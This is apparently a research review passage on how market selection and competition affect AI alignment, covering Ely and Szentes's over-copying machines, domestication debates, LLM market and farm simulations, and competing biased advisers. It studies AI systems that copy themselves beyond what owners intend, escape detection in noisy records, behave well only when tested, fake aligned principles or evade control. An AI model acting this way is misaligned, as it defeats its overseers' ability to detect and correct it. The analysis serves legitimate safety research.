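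Firms sell no consumption goods, so they can't pay for electricity, and its price is 0. Machines must also be free, because otherwise a firm could use free electricity to make several copies and sell them at a profit. The machines in use must keep copying as long as they have electricity. If they stopped at 1.1 copies, a firm could give one of them enough free electricity to pass that point and sell the consumption goods it then produced. Machines in this equilibrium therefore have $h$ equal to the largest output a machine can produce, which is 4 in the example.

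Adding a few good machines cannot rescue this economy, because no new variant can spread through it. Every machine gets only enough electricity for one unit of output, so it can make at most one copy of itself. An aligned machine would make that copy and have nothing left over for people. It would make consumption goods if it had more electricity, but firms don't know which machines to give more to. A machine with $h = 0.9$ would supply people with 0.1 units each generation, but it would leave only 0.9 successors, so its line would gradually disappear.

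Hadfield and Koh call the outcome a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem". An inefficient competitive equilibrium exists, and it is the only one that survives copying errors.

### If buyers see a noisy record

Ely and Szentes think the most relevant case lies between these extremes, where buyers can't read a machine's internals but can see some of its performance.

Before buying a machine, everyone sees a public record of how many copies its parent made. The record is a signal

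$$S = \text{copies made by the parent} + X,$$

where $X$ is random noise between $-a$ and $a$. Nobody sees the true number. Because a copy inherits its parent's software, the record is evidence about the machine on sale. Prices can depend on it.

Suppose $a$ is 0.1. An aligned parent makes one copy, so its record falls between 0.9 and 1.1. A parent that makes 1.01 copies has a record between 0.91 and 1.11. Only a record above 1.1 proves that the parent made too many.

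The two kinds of competitive equilibrium are the same as before. In the efficient one, all machines with a record between $1-a$ and $1+a$ sell for the same price. Buyers know that the machines on sale are aligned, so they attribute differences within this range to noise. This remains sensible when a few faulty machines appear. Suppose the noise is most likely to be near zero and becomes steadily less likely as it approaches 0.1 in either direction, and that one machine in a million makes 1% too many copies. A record of 1.099 is then 11 times as likely to come from a faulty parent as from an aligned one. But the chance that the parent was faulty is still only about 11 in a million, which is too small for any buyer to demand a noticeable discount.

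#### The proof

Ely and Szentes show that some over-copying machine invades the efficient equilibrium, however small $a$ is. This holds even if buyers respond to any record outside the normal range in the harshest possible way, by destroying all the copies.

Take a machine with $h$ slightly above 1. It gets the normal amount of electricity, which in the efficient economy is enough to make $h$ copies. Its record stays within the normal range if $h + X \le 1 + a$, or in other words if the noise is no greater than $1 + a - h$. Let $G$ be the distribution function of the noise, so that $G(x)$ is the probability that $X$ is at most $x$. The average number of copies that escape detection is then

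$$R(h) = h\,G(1 + a - h).$$

The copies that escape look like any others, so they get the normal amount of electricity. They have the same $h$, and their records have fresh noise. The line therefore grows on average by a factor of at least $R(h)$ each generation. It could grow faster if buyers kept some of the suspicious copies.

At $h = 1$ the bound is $G(a) = 1$, since the noise never exceeds $a$. The question is whether it rises or falls as $h$ increases from there. Its derivative is

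$$R'(h) = G(1 + a - h) - h\,g(1 + a - h),$$

where $g$ is the density of the noise. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from being caught more often. As $h$ approaches 1, the first term approaches $G(a) = 1$ and the second approaches $g(a)$.

Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous. It is zero beyond $a$, because the noise never exceeds $a$, so by continuity it is also zero at $a$. The derivative of $R$ at $h = 1$ is therefore 1. Since $R$ equals 1 at that point, it exceeds 1 for some $h$ above 1. A machine with that $h$ outgrows the aligned machines, so the efficient equilibrium is unstable.

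A machine that makes slightly too many copies of itself is exposed only when the noise in its record is near its maximum. The continuity assumption ensures that this is very rare, so the expected loss from detection is smaller than the gain from the extra copies. This result depends on the continuity assumption, not on the size of the noise.

### The bound with triangular noise

The size of the effect is easiest to see with triangular noise, whose density is highest at zero and falls in a straight line to zero at $-a$ and $a$. Write $\varepsilon = h - 1$ for the share of excess copies. As long as $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $a$, the probability that the record goes above the normal range is $\varepsilon^2/(2a^2)$, which gives

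$$R = (1 + \varepsilon)\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2a^2}\right).$$

The gain from copying is proportional to the excess $\varepsilon$, and the risk of detection is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ halves the gain but cuts the risk to a quarter. The numbers for $a = 0.1$ are as follows.

| Excess copies | Chance that the record gives the machine away | Growth bound $R$ | Change per generation at the bound |
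|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 1.0037 | +0.37% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0050 | +0.50% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 | −8.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.550 | −45% |

A machine that makes 1% too many copies loses only one record in 200 to detection, so its line grows by about 0.5% a generation. If prices don't change, a line that starts as one machine in a million matches the original population after roughly 2,800 generations. That would take 2,800 years if firms replaced their machines annually, but less than four months if software copied itself every hour.

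Buyers catch the machine that makes 5% too many copies often enough to reduce its bound to about 0.92. That machine might still spread if buyers were more lenient, because the bound assumes that they destroy every copy with a suspicious record. One successful variant is enough to make the equilibrium unstable, and the 1% machine succeeds even against the harshest buyers.

More accurate records help, but they can't stop the invasion. The next table shows the variant with the highest bound for different amounts of noise.

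| Largest possible noise, $a$ | Excess copies of the fastest variant | Its growth per generation | Excess above which the bound is below 1 | Generations to match the original population from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 10.4% | 37% | about 140 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.50% | 2.0% | about 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.02% | about 276,000 |

When the noise is small, the fastest variant has an excess of about $a^2$ and grows by about $a^2/2$ per generation. Making the record ten times as accurate therefore slows the variant's spread by a factor of about 100. The theorem addresses only whether a variant eventually spreads, so it treats all these cases alike. For people living in the economy, the difference between 140 and 276,000 generations might matter more than the eventual outcome, which is the same in both cases.

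Buyers need much better information here than in the earlier lemons example, where catching two in five unsound systems was enough. That test had to separate only two fixed kinds of system. Copying errors can be of any size, and a test that reliably catches large ones can still miss small ones. Every faulty machine that escapes the test also produces more machines that can escape it, whereas unsound systems in the lemons example did not multiply when they went undetected.

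### Why noisy records don't rescue consumption

The noisy record doesn't make the zero-consumption economy easier to escape. Each machine in that economy has enough electricity for one unit of output and makes one copy, so normal records again range from $1-a$ to $1+a$.

Suppose a few aligned machines appear. They also make one copy each, and their records look the same as the other machines'. Buyers cannot identify them and give them the extra electricity they would need to make consumption goods. The same is true of any other variant with $h$ above 1, which would make more copies with more electricity but has only enough for one.

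Variants with $h$ below 1 do leave different records. A machine that makes 0.9 copies will sometimes have a record below the normal range, and buyers might then recognise its offspring as unusual and give them as much electricity as they can use. The offspring would make a lot of consumption goods for a while, but they would still make only 0.9 copies each, so each generation would be 10% smaller than the last, whatever buyers do. No variant outgrows the existing machines, so the zero-consumption equilibrium is evolutionarily stable.

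The theorem compares these two resting points, not the path between them. Once over-copying machines became common, prices and buyers' beliefs would change, and the growth bound would no longer apply. The worked example gives some idea of how a small fault could lead to a very large loss. If machines with a 1% excess have replaced all the aligned ones, and firms keep dividing the electricity equally among all the machines, people at first consume 0.99 units instead of 1. The number of machines then grows by 1% a generation, so each machine gets less electricity and a larger share of its output goes into copies. After 70 generations there are twice as many machines and people consume about 0.65 units, and after about 110 generations they consume nothing.

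## How far does the collapse result depend on its assumptions?

The collapse that Ely and Szentes describe starts with a machine that makes slightly too many copies of itself and is almost never caught. Its chance of being caught depends on the noise in the records buyers see, and the consequences depend on how buyers respond. Changing the assumptions about the noise or the response can keep the economy efficient, though some of these fixes are fragile.

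### Noise with a hard edge

Buyers can't read a machine's software. They see only a noisy record of its parent's copying. The proof requires the density of the noise to fall continuously to zero at its limits, $-a$ and $a$, which makes extreme errors in the record very rare.

Suppose instead that every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely. A parent that makes 1% too many copies then has a record above the normal range 0.01/0.2 = 5% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the triangular noise used earlier. If buyers destroy all the copies whenever this happens, the average number that survive is 1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96, so the line can shrink. For an excess of $\varepsilon$ and uniform noise, the growth bound is

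$$R = (1+\varepsilon)\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2a}\right),$$

which is below 1 for every positive excess when $a$ is 0.1. The proof of instability no longer works.

A small excess is advantageous if the density of the noise at its upper limit is below 1, but not if it is above 1. Triangular noise has a density of zero there, so a small excess is advantageous however accurate the record is. Uniform noise has a density of $1/(2a)$, which is 5 when $a$ is 0.1 but only 0.5 when $a$ is 1. When the noise has a hard edge, as uniform noise does, a sufficiently accurate record is enough to stop the invasion, provided buyers destroy the suspicious copies.

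Few real measurements have errors like this. When an error is the sum of many small ones, large errors are usually rarer than small ones, as Ely and Szentes assume. Their assumption that a machine can make 1.01 copies may be less realistic. If copies come only in whole numbers, a machine with a 1% excess makes two copies in one generation out of 100 and one copy in each of the others. A record with errors of at most 0.1 would reveal the second copy every time, however the errors are distributed. If buyers then destroyed both copies, the line would shrink by 1% a generation. But an AI system could spread in smaller steps, for example by giving its successor slightly more computing capacity than its owner intended.

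### Paying nothing for suspicious machines

If buyers pay nothing for suspicious copies instead of destroying them, a firm that gets such a machine for free still has to decide whether to plug it in, which depends on what its copies will sell for. The efficient economy is compatible with any price for ordinary machines.

In the earlier example, a machine turns one unit of electricity, costing 1, into two units of output. Suppose that ordinary machines sell for 1, that noise is uniform with $a = 0.1$, and that the owner of a suspicious machine correctly guesses that it has a 1% excess. The machine makes 0.99 consumption goods and 1.01 copies, and 95% of the time the copies have normal records and sell for the full price. Expected revenue is about 1.95, so the owner earns about 0.95 after paying for electricity by running the machine at full power. The line grows by 1% a generation, and the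 efficient outcome is unstable again. A zero price would hardly last anyway, since firms would compete for a free machine that earned so much.

If ordinary machines also sell for nothing, the owner of a suspicious machine would earn 0.99 by running it on electricity that costs 1, so the owner leaves it unplugged. The line then shrinks by about 4% a generation, and the efficient outcome is stable. This stability is rather fragile, because at that price the owner of an ordinary machine also earns no more by running it than by leaving it idle. At prices in between, the outcome depends on how large a fault the owners of suspicious machines expect.

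### If buyers expect some faulty machines

If buyers know that 10% of machines have a 1% excess, instead of believing that every machine with a normal record is aligned, then a buyer who sees a record of 1.099 should put the chance of a fault at about 55%. Under triangular noise, that record is 11 times as likely to come from a faulty parent as from an aligned one.

This knowledge gives the buyer little reason to scrap the machine. Even a buyer who was certain that a machine had a 1% excess would lose at most 0.01 consumption goods a generation by running it, apart from any effect on the price of its copies, but would give up the other 0.99 by scrapping it. Better-informed beliefs might lower the price a little, but they wouldn't lead buyers to scrap these machines.

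A compulsory rule could do much more. With triangular noise and $a = 0.1$, suppose the law requires firms to scrap every copy whose record is above 1.095, even though aligned machines can have records of up to 1.1. The table shows what happens to different machines that receive the normal amount of electricity.

| Copies made | Chance of a record above 1.095 | Average number of copies that survive |
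|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.125% | 0.9988 |
| 1.005 | 0.5% | 1.0000 |
| 1.010 | 1.125% | 0.9986 |
| 1.020 | 3.125% | 0.9881 |

Machines with an excess of about 0.5% now replace themselves exactly, and every other kind declines. People consume 0.995 units instead of 1, because the economy has to make a few machines that it then scraps. So the economy can be stable, with people losing only half a percent of their consumption, even with the same noisy records that lead to zero consumption in the theorem.

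The market wouldn't produce this rule by itself. Once all machines are alike, a record of 1.097 is just bad luck, so any buyer would be willing to use the machine. Buyers in the inspection game had the same problem once all sellers behaved. The collapse therefore comes from a lack of commitment as well as a lack of information. The rule also assumes that the regulator knows the distribution of the noise and that firms don't hide copies or falsify records.

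### Pooling records, recalling machines and retraining them

Buyers in the model see only one parent's record. They could learn more from a longer family history, because the noise averages out while the fault stays the same. Distinguishing a 1% excess from no excess takes the records of about 180 successive generations, assuming triangular noise and a 5% chance of error either way. A line that starts as one machine in a million and grows by 1% a generation needs about 1,400 generations to match the original population, so buyers with this longer history would find it before then.

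Records would come too late to reveal very small faults. The number of records needed rises with the square of $1/\varepsilon$, while the time a faulty line needs to spread rises only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. For an excess of 0.1%, the faulty line would match the original population after about 13,800 generations, but buyers would need about 18,000 generations of records to detect the fault.

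Combining the records of relatives is much faster. If buyers know that 1,000 machines have the same software, the average of one generation's records is accurate to about 0.0013, which is enough to reveal a 1% excess at once. Real AI systems are well suited to this because many copies run from identical files. Engineers can also check whether two files are identical by comparing their fingerprints, short numbers that almost certainly differ if the files differ at all. This comparison would reveal an accidental copying error immediately, even if nobody understood what the error did.

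A fingerprint is less useful when the new version is supposed to be different, as when AI systems help train their successors. A buyer would know that the software had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Pooled records would still help, but only once many copies of the new version were in use.

Ely and Szentes also rule out repairs. If firms could restore a sound original every 100 generations, a 1% fault could spread by a factor of at most about 2.7 before each reset. But firms would have little incentive to pay for repairs, for the same reason they had little incentive to scrap faulty machines. A developer, an insurer or a regulator would probably need to organise a recall.

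Retraining is less certain than restoring a file, because later training can undo it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that learns from experience whether its environment rewards finishing a task or following a rule of conduct. If the agent remembers everything, a longer period of training in good conduct takes proportionally more task-only training to reverse. For example, if the agent starts with one imaginary success for each action, chooses actions in proportion to their successes, and sees good conduct rewarded 100 times, it then breaks the rule about 1% of the time. After 11 rounds that reward only the task, it breaks the rule about 11% of the time, and after 100 rounds, half the time. Good conduct is easier to undo in an agent with limited memory. Brennan and colleagues illustrate these effects with small neural networks, but note that their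 experiments don't establish that deployed language models learn in the same way.

### Is AI more like a farm animal or a weed?

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich question the whole comparison with natural selection. They are answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. They reply that selection produces very different creatures depending on who controls it. People have bred many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacked its owner often left no offspring. In their view, AI systems are similarly domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and copy. A system that began to reproduce without supervision would "go feral", which they agree could be very dangerous.

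Ely and Szentes's machines are only partly domesticated, because firms control their electricity but not their copying. If the domestication argument is right, the theorem is therefore still valid but does not describe the present market, where developers decide when to release a new model. The argument seems right for now, but it would become less convincing if firms let AI systems choose the training data, settings and computing budgets of their successors.

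Boudry and Friederich also address the objection that people can't see inside AI systems. They note that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA, and that competition has made aviation safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because owners could see that a dog was aggressive and passengers heard about crashes. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters". *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes a similar point about AI, that people will inevitably judge complex systems by their behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures.

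The disagreement is partly about whether a fault can build up unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich write that they know of no compelling reason to expect AI systems to become slightly more selfish in each generation without their designers responding. One possible reason, from Ely and Szentes's proof, is that a small enough excess almost never shows up in a noisy record, even without deception by the machine. But the calculations above suggest that designers could often respond in time if they pooled their evidence or committed to scrapping doubtful machines.

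There is also disagreement about how close AI systems are to reproducing on their own. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry describes the distinction that Müller and colleagues draw between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Those experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but they don't show a population surviving and evolving outside human control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

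### A market that bred bad calculators

Market selection can degrade a trait that nobody meant to change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. Each copy started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When a copy went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

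In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for each token they wrote. A third version removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random, to show the effect of rewording alone. Each version ran ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
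|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none could have planned to cut corners. The token charge favoured prompts that discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning, such as "Silence is mandatory", and the model is much less accurate when it doesn't. Random rewording seemed, if anything, to raise accuracy, but the change was not statistically significant. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

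The experiment is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because the experimenters' rules controlled all reproduction. The market with the token charge resembles one where customers pay for answers they can't check and sellers pay for computing. Accuracy collapsed within 25 rounds, without the tiny copying errors or thousands of generations in Ely and Szentes's model. But the market paid the same for right and wrong answers, whereas most real customers notice at least some mistakes. A market that charged for both errors and tokens would be a better guide to how much checking is enough, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test one.

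### AI agents that refuse to trade with selfish ones

AI systems might be able to discipline each other even if buyers are too poorly informed to do so. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies an economy where AI agents make all the decisions and people only receive what the agents give them. Each agent runs a farm that grows either hops or barley, and must trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. It sends some beer to people and invests the rest in winning new farms, which inherit its principles. Agents can see each other's principles before they trade, whereas Ely and Szentes assume that nobody can read the machines.

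Suppose generous farms give away half their beer. If everyone trades with everyone, a selfish farm invests twice as much as a generous one and wins twice as many new farms, so simple altruism dies out.

A rule against trading with selfish farms helps at first. But while almost all farms share, a farm that shares and trades with anyone does just as well as one that enforces the rule. Enforcement can then gradually disappear, which lets selfish farms spread. A further rule against trading with farms that don't enforce the first one has the same weakness one step later. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable. A recursive rule is stable because farms that follow it refuse to trade with anyone whose principles are weaker, including anyone who has dropped this rule. A few newcomers with weaker principles can trade only with each other, so they soon disappear.

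The recursive rule protects against a few selfish farms but does badly against many. Let $u$ be the share of selfish farms. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability $1-u$ and invests half its beer, while a selfish farm finds one with probability $u$ and invests everything. Enforcers therefore do better only if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-u) > u, \quad \text{or} \quad u < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Selfish farms take over once they make up a third of the population, while enforcers need two-thirds. In a population of ten, Chassang's formulas give a single selfish farm a 2.6% chance of taking over from enforcers, and a single enforcer a 0.005% chance of taking over from selfish farms. If farms switch type at very low rates that are equal in both directions, the population spends only about 0.2% of its time in the generous state, and larger populations spend even less.

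In Chassang's solution, enforcers are strict only when they are common. When they are a minority, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer, so selfish farms have no advantage over them. Once they are a large enough majority, they refuse to trade with others and then begin to share. In the two-type model, when switches are very rare, the population spends at least half its time in the state where everyone follows this conditional rule.

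#### The simulation

Chassang also tested these rules with language models. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made every decision. Each round, 40 farms died and the survivors won the replacements in proportion to the beer they had invested. The agents also revised their own principles every round. Each agent had ten slots for principles, and there was a 25% chance that one slot would be rewritten from scratch based on the farm's latest results.

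All farms in a run started with the same principles. The simplest set required them to return at least half their beer to people and avoid rotten seeds. The second added a rule against trading with anyone who did not commit to returning at least 40%. The third added the recursive rule. In the conditional version, farms returned 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise, and applied all their trading restrictions only if the average share in the previous round was above 40%. The table shows averages over ten runs.

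| Starting principles | Share of beer returned to people | Beer returned | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Refuse farms that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive rule | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Conditional rule | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The recursive rule raised the share that people received but hardly changed the amount, because the farms refused so many trades. The conditional rule gave people about 25% more beer than the recursive one, a borderline significant difference ($p \approx 0.05$). The conditional rule also came first when Chassang repeated the simulation with two other models, although one of those tests used only one run for each set of principles.

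None of the rules kept the farms aligned permanently. Under the first three, the share returned to people fell to about 6% by rounds 80 to 100, and sharing also declined steadily under the conditional rule. Both natural selection and the overwriting of principles contributed to this. A principle in one slot had a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round, so along any line of farms it had only about an 8% chance of lasting all 100 rounds, even if selfishness brought no advantage. Unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, Chassang did not report a version with random replacement, which would have separated the effects of selection and overwriting. The conditional rule also mentions sharing in several of its principles, which may have helped it last.

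The assumption that agents can see each other's principles is at least as important as the choice of rule. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but that checking whether a model applies it to every decision may be hard. A selfish agent that could display generous principles would get the benefits of trade without acting generously. The method also needs production to remain decentralised, because an agent that can make everything itself loses nothing when others refuse to trade.

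### If people reward the systems that help them

People in Chassang's economy have no influence after the start. Lo and Zhao give them some influence, because AI systems that use the same technology can all fail together and may need people to restore them. People observe, with some error, which systems have helped them, and can choose to restore those first. Helping people slows a system's reproduction in normal times but insures it against a shared failure.

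A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how this could favour alignment. In a normal generation, a selfish system leaves two successors and an aligned one leaves one. In one generation out of ten, every system fails and people restore only the aligned ones. A family of systems that were all selfish would die out at the first failure. If a share $f$ of the family is aligned, it grows by a factor of $2-f$ in normal generations and $f$ in a failure, so its long-run growth rate is

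$$0.9\ln(2-f) + 0.1\ln f.$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.2. Selection would therefore favour families in which a fifth of the systems are aligned, even if none of them cared about people.

The insurance loses its value if selfish systems also recover. In the example, alignment disappears once about 18% of selfish systems come back after a failure, either because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their model, and they also find that a growing AI population can weaken the incentive by spreading limited human help over more systems. Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining.

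People may also stop rewarding the right systems. Judging which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, so each person would rather leave the judging to others. The scrapping rule has the same weakness, because no single buyer had enough reason to discard a doubtful machine. Punishing selfish systems more severely is not a reliable substitute. Lo and Zhao show that, when people make mistakes in judging behaviour, penalties that are too weak let systems gain from being selfish, and penalties that are too strong can favour systems that only appear aligned or evade control.

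## Can a buyer get good service from AI systems that are all misaligned?

A buyer may get good advice even if every AI system on the market is misaligned, as long as the systems are misaligned in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition between such systems can serve a user nearly as well as one perfectly aligned system. This doesn't work if the systems share a bias. The buyer then needs terms that work for an agent whose goals nobody knows, and Bergemann and colleagues study how much such terms can achieve.

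### Competing advisers

In Collina and colleagues' model, a user must choose an action, such as prescribing a particular drug, without knowing everything that matters. Several AI providers all have the same extra information. Each provider cares about which action the user takes and how it turns out, but its goals differ from the user's. The providers commit in advance to how their systems will respond in any conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user observes these commitments, consults the systems and then acts.

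The central assumption, which Collina and colleagues call market alignment, is that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. Let $u(a,y)$ be what action $a$ is worth to the user in situation $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ what it is worth to provider $i$. There must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

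for every action and situation. No single provider's goals have to be close to the user's. Nobody has to know the weights either, because they appear only in the proof.

### Opposite biases

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, of whom 40 would do better on drug A and 60 on drug B. The doctor can't tell which patients are which, but two AI systems can, one from the maker of A and one from the maker of B. Each maker values a correct prescription at 1 and any prescription of its own drug at an extra 1.5. The doctor cares only about correct prescriptions. Since every patient gets exactly one of the drugs, the average of the two makers' goals is the doctor's goal plus a constant 0.75, so $\varepsilon$ is zero.

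If only A's system were available, it could recommend A for all 40 patients who need it and for 40 of the 60 who don't. Half of those recommendations would be right, so a doctor who follows advice when indifferent would follow them. But the doctor would get only 60 prescriptions right, the same number as by giving everyone B without advice.

| What the doctor does | Correct prescriptions | Value to A's maker | Value to B's maker |
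|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A's biased advice | 60 | 180 | 90 |
| Gives everyone B | 60 | 60 | 210 |
| Follows honest advice | 100 | 160 | 190 |

With both systems on the market, neither of the bad outcomes can last. If the doctor follows A's biased advice, B's maker gets 90 but could get 190 by offering honest advice, which the doctor would prefer. If the doctor gives everyone B, A's maker has the same reason to be honest. The makers' combined value is always 150 plus twice the number of correct prescriptions, so whenever there are mistakes, at least one maker could do better by offering honest advice. All 100 prescriptions are therefore correct in every equilibrium.

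### A shared bias

Now suppose both providers take money from the maker of A. Each gets 180 from biased advice and 160 from honest advice, so neither has an incentive to be honest, and the doctor is right 60 times out of 100. Every weighted mix of their goals still favours A. The error $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5 per prescription, which is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Adding ten more providers with the same bias wouldn't help, but adding one that favoured B just as strongly would restore the full guarantee.

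A shared bias also has to be strong enough to change the providers' advice. If they valued a prescription of A at less than 1, they would still give honest advice, because they would value a correct prescription more.

The assumption can fail less visibly when one option has no sponsor. Collina and colleagues use a similar medical example and note that all the relevant drug companies have to take part. Suppose a cheap generic drug is also available, but its makers don't fund any AI. The biases towards A and B still offset each other, but together they work against the generic. With the numbers above, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.375 and the guarantee falls to 25 correct prescriptions out of 100.

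Providers can have the same bias even if they have no sponsor in common. For example, they all save money by cutting quality that users can't see, and no mix of their goals removes that motive.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let $U^*$ be the payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the user would get from one perfectly aligned system with the same information. Collina and colleagues prove guarantees for three ways of using the market. Each guarantee holds in every Nash equilibrium, which is a set of commitments where no provider can gain by changing only its own.

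| What the user does | Extra condition | Guaranteed payoff | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consults every system, then takes the best action | A perfectly aligned system could show the user the best action | $U^* - 2\varepsilon$ | How each system responds to any conversation, and how likely each situation is |
| Evaluates every system, then uses only the best | None | $U^* - 2\varepsilon$ | The average payoff from using each system |
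| States beliefs honestly in long conversations, then usually picks the action that looks best | The user's and the systems' information overlap | Close to the best possible payoff, minus $2\varepsilon$ and other errors | How to update beliefs correctly after each message |

The user doesn't need to know what any provider wants in any of these cases, which makes the approach attractive for buyers who can't read an AI system's objective. But a user who consults every system has to know how each would answer any question and draw the correct statistical conclusion from their answers. No real buyer can do this, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume implausibly good reasoning by the user and that the providers would find the equilibrium hard to compute.

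The guarantee for honest conversation relaxes the requirement that a perfect system could reveal the exact best action. It requires that each side's information be less useful once the other side's is known, as with two noisy readings of the same symptom. But the bound is weak. Even with only two possible actions and perfect market alignment, it guarantees a payoff within 0.2 of the best possible only after more than $10^{24}$ rounds of conversation. Real conversations might well converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

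Picking one system after an evaluation is the most realistic version, because companies already choose suppliers this way. The proof also extends to a buyer who makes mistakes. If the buyer's estimate of each system's value is off by at most $\eta$, the guarantee becomes

$$U^* - 2\max(\varepsilon, \eta).$$

So small errors in a trial do limited harm. But a system that recognises trials and behaves well only in them can make $\eta$ large, and the guarantee is then very weak. The guarantee also requires that the buyer receive the same system it evaluated.

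In this version, rejected providers still care what the user does, as a drug maker would. A fee for being chosen would strengthen the guarantee by giving rejected providers another reason to make a better offer.

Consulting several biased systems is not enough unless their providers also compete by changing what they offer in response to each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, where two-thirds of defendants are guilty and the two lawyers' goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway, and the defence lawyer presents half of the guilty as innocent. The judge hears from both and still gets a third of the cases wrong.

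*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to several providers and many users, who may want different things. One of its conditions reverses the original assumption by requiring each provider's goals to be close to a weighted mix of the users' goals.

### Tests of the assumption

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match a person better than any one model. For ethical judgements, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, stood in for the person, with instructions to judge 1,000 scenarios by common sense. The AI systems were 100 copies of the same model with reworded instructions. For films, the researchers compared another 100 variants with real people's average ratings.

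The best weighted mix of all 100 systems had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single system for ethics and 71% lower for films, or 75% lower for films when the weights did not have to add up to 1. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. Results were similar when they started from six different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different film genres.

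They also compared the answers of nine language models with those of real respondents to American opinion polls, using 50 people for each of the four topics they report. The best weighted mix again consistently beat the best single model. Part of this gain may come from hedging, because a mix gives less extreme predictions, which makes its squared errors smaller when it is wrong.

These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, while market alignment limits the largest error. A mix could match a person well on most questions and still be badly wrong on an important one. The simple average also did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single system. That counts against one reason for expecting market alignment, the idea that developers all aim at the user's goals and miss in random directions. If their misses were independent and cancelled out on average, about 415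 systems would bring the simple average within 0.1 of the user's goals with 95% confidence, given ten actions and ten situations. But no number of systems is enough if the misses have something in common.

The simulated competition shows how rivals improve an offer step by step. In one invented market there are three situations, each with a different best action worth 0.92 to the user, and a safe action that is always worth 0.78. Five AI systems have different preferences. If the situations are equally likely, the calculation goes as follows:

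- The most helpful system initially recommends the best action in situation 1 and the safe action otherwise, which gives the user 0.83.
- A rival that badly wants the best action in situation 2 recommends it there and matches the existing offer elsewhere. The user switches and gets 0.87.
- Another rival does the same for situation 3, and the user gets 0.92, the most possible.

In this market, a second invented market, and a third based on film ratings, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. Adding providers generally helped, and going from one provider to two often helped considerably. These simulations test the theory under its own assumptions, including that the user knows exactly what each offer is worth.

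### How different are real models?

If all the leading models make the same mistakes, buyers might gain little from having several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
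|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

People also tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answers, so random guessing is a weak baseline. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A typical difference in one model's accuracy (one standard deviation) mattered more than twice as much. Buying from several companies may therefore add less diversity than it seems to.

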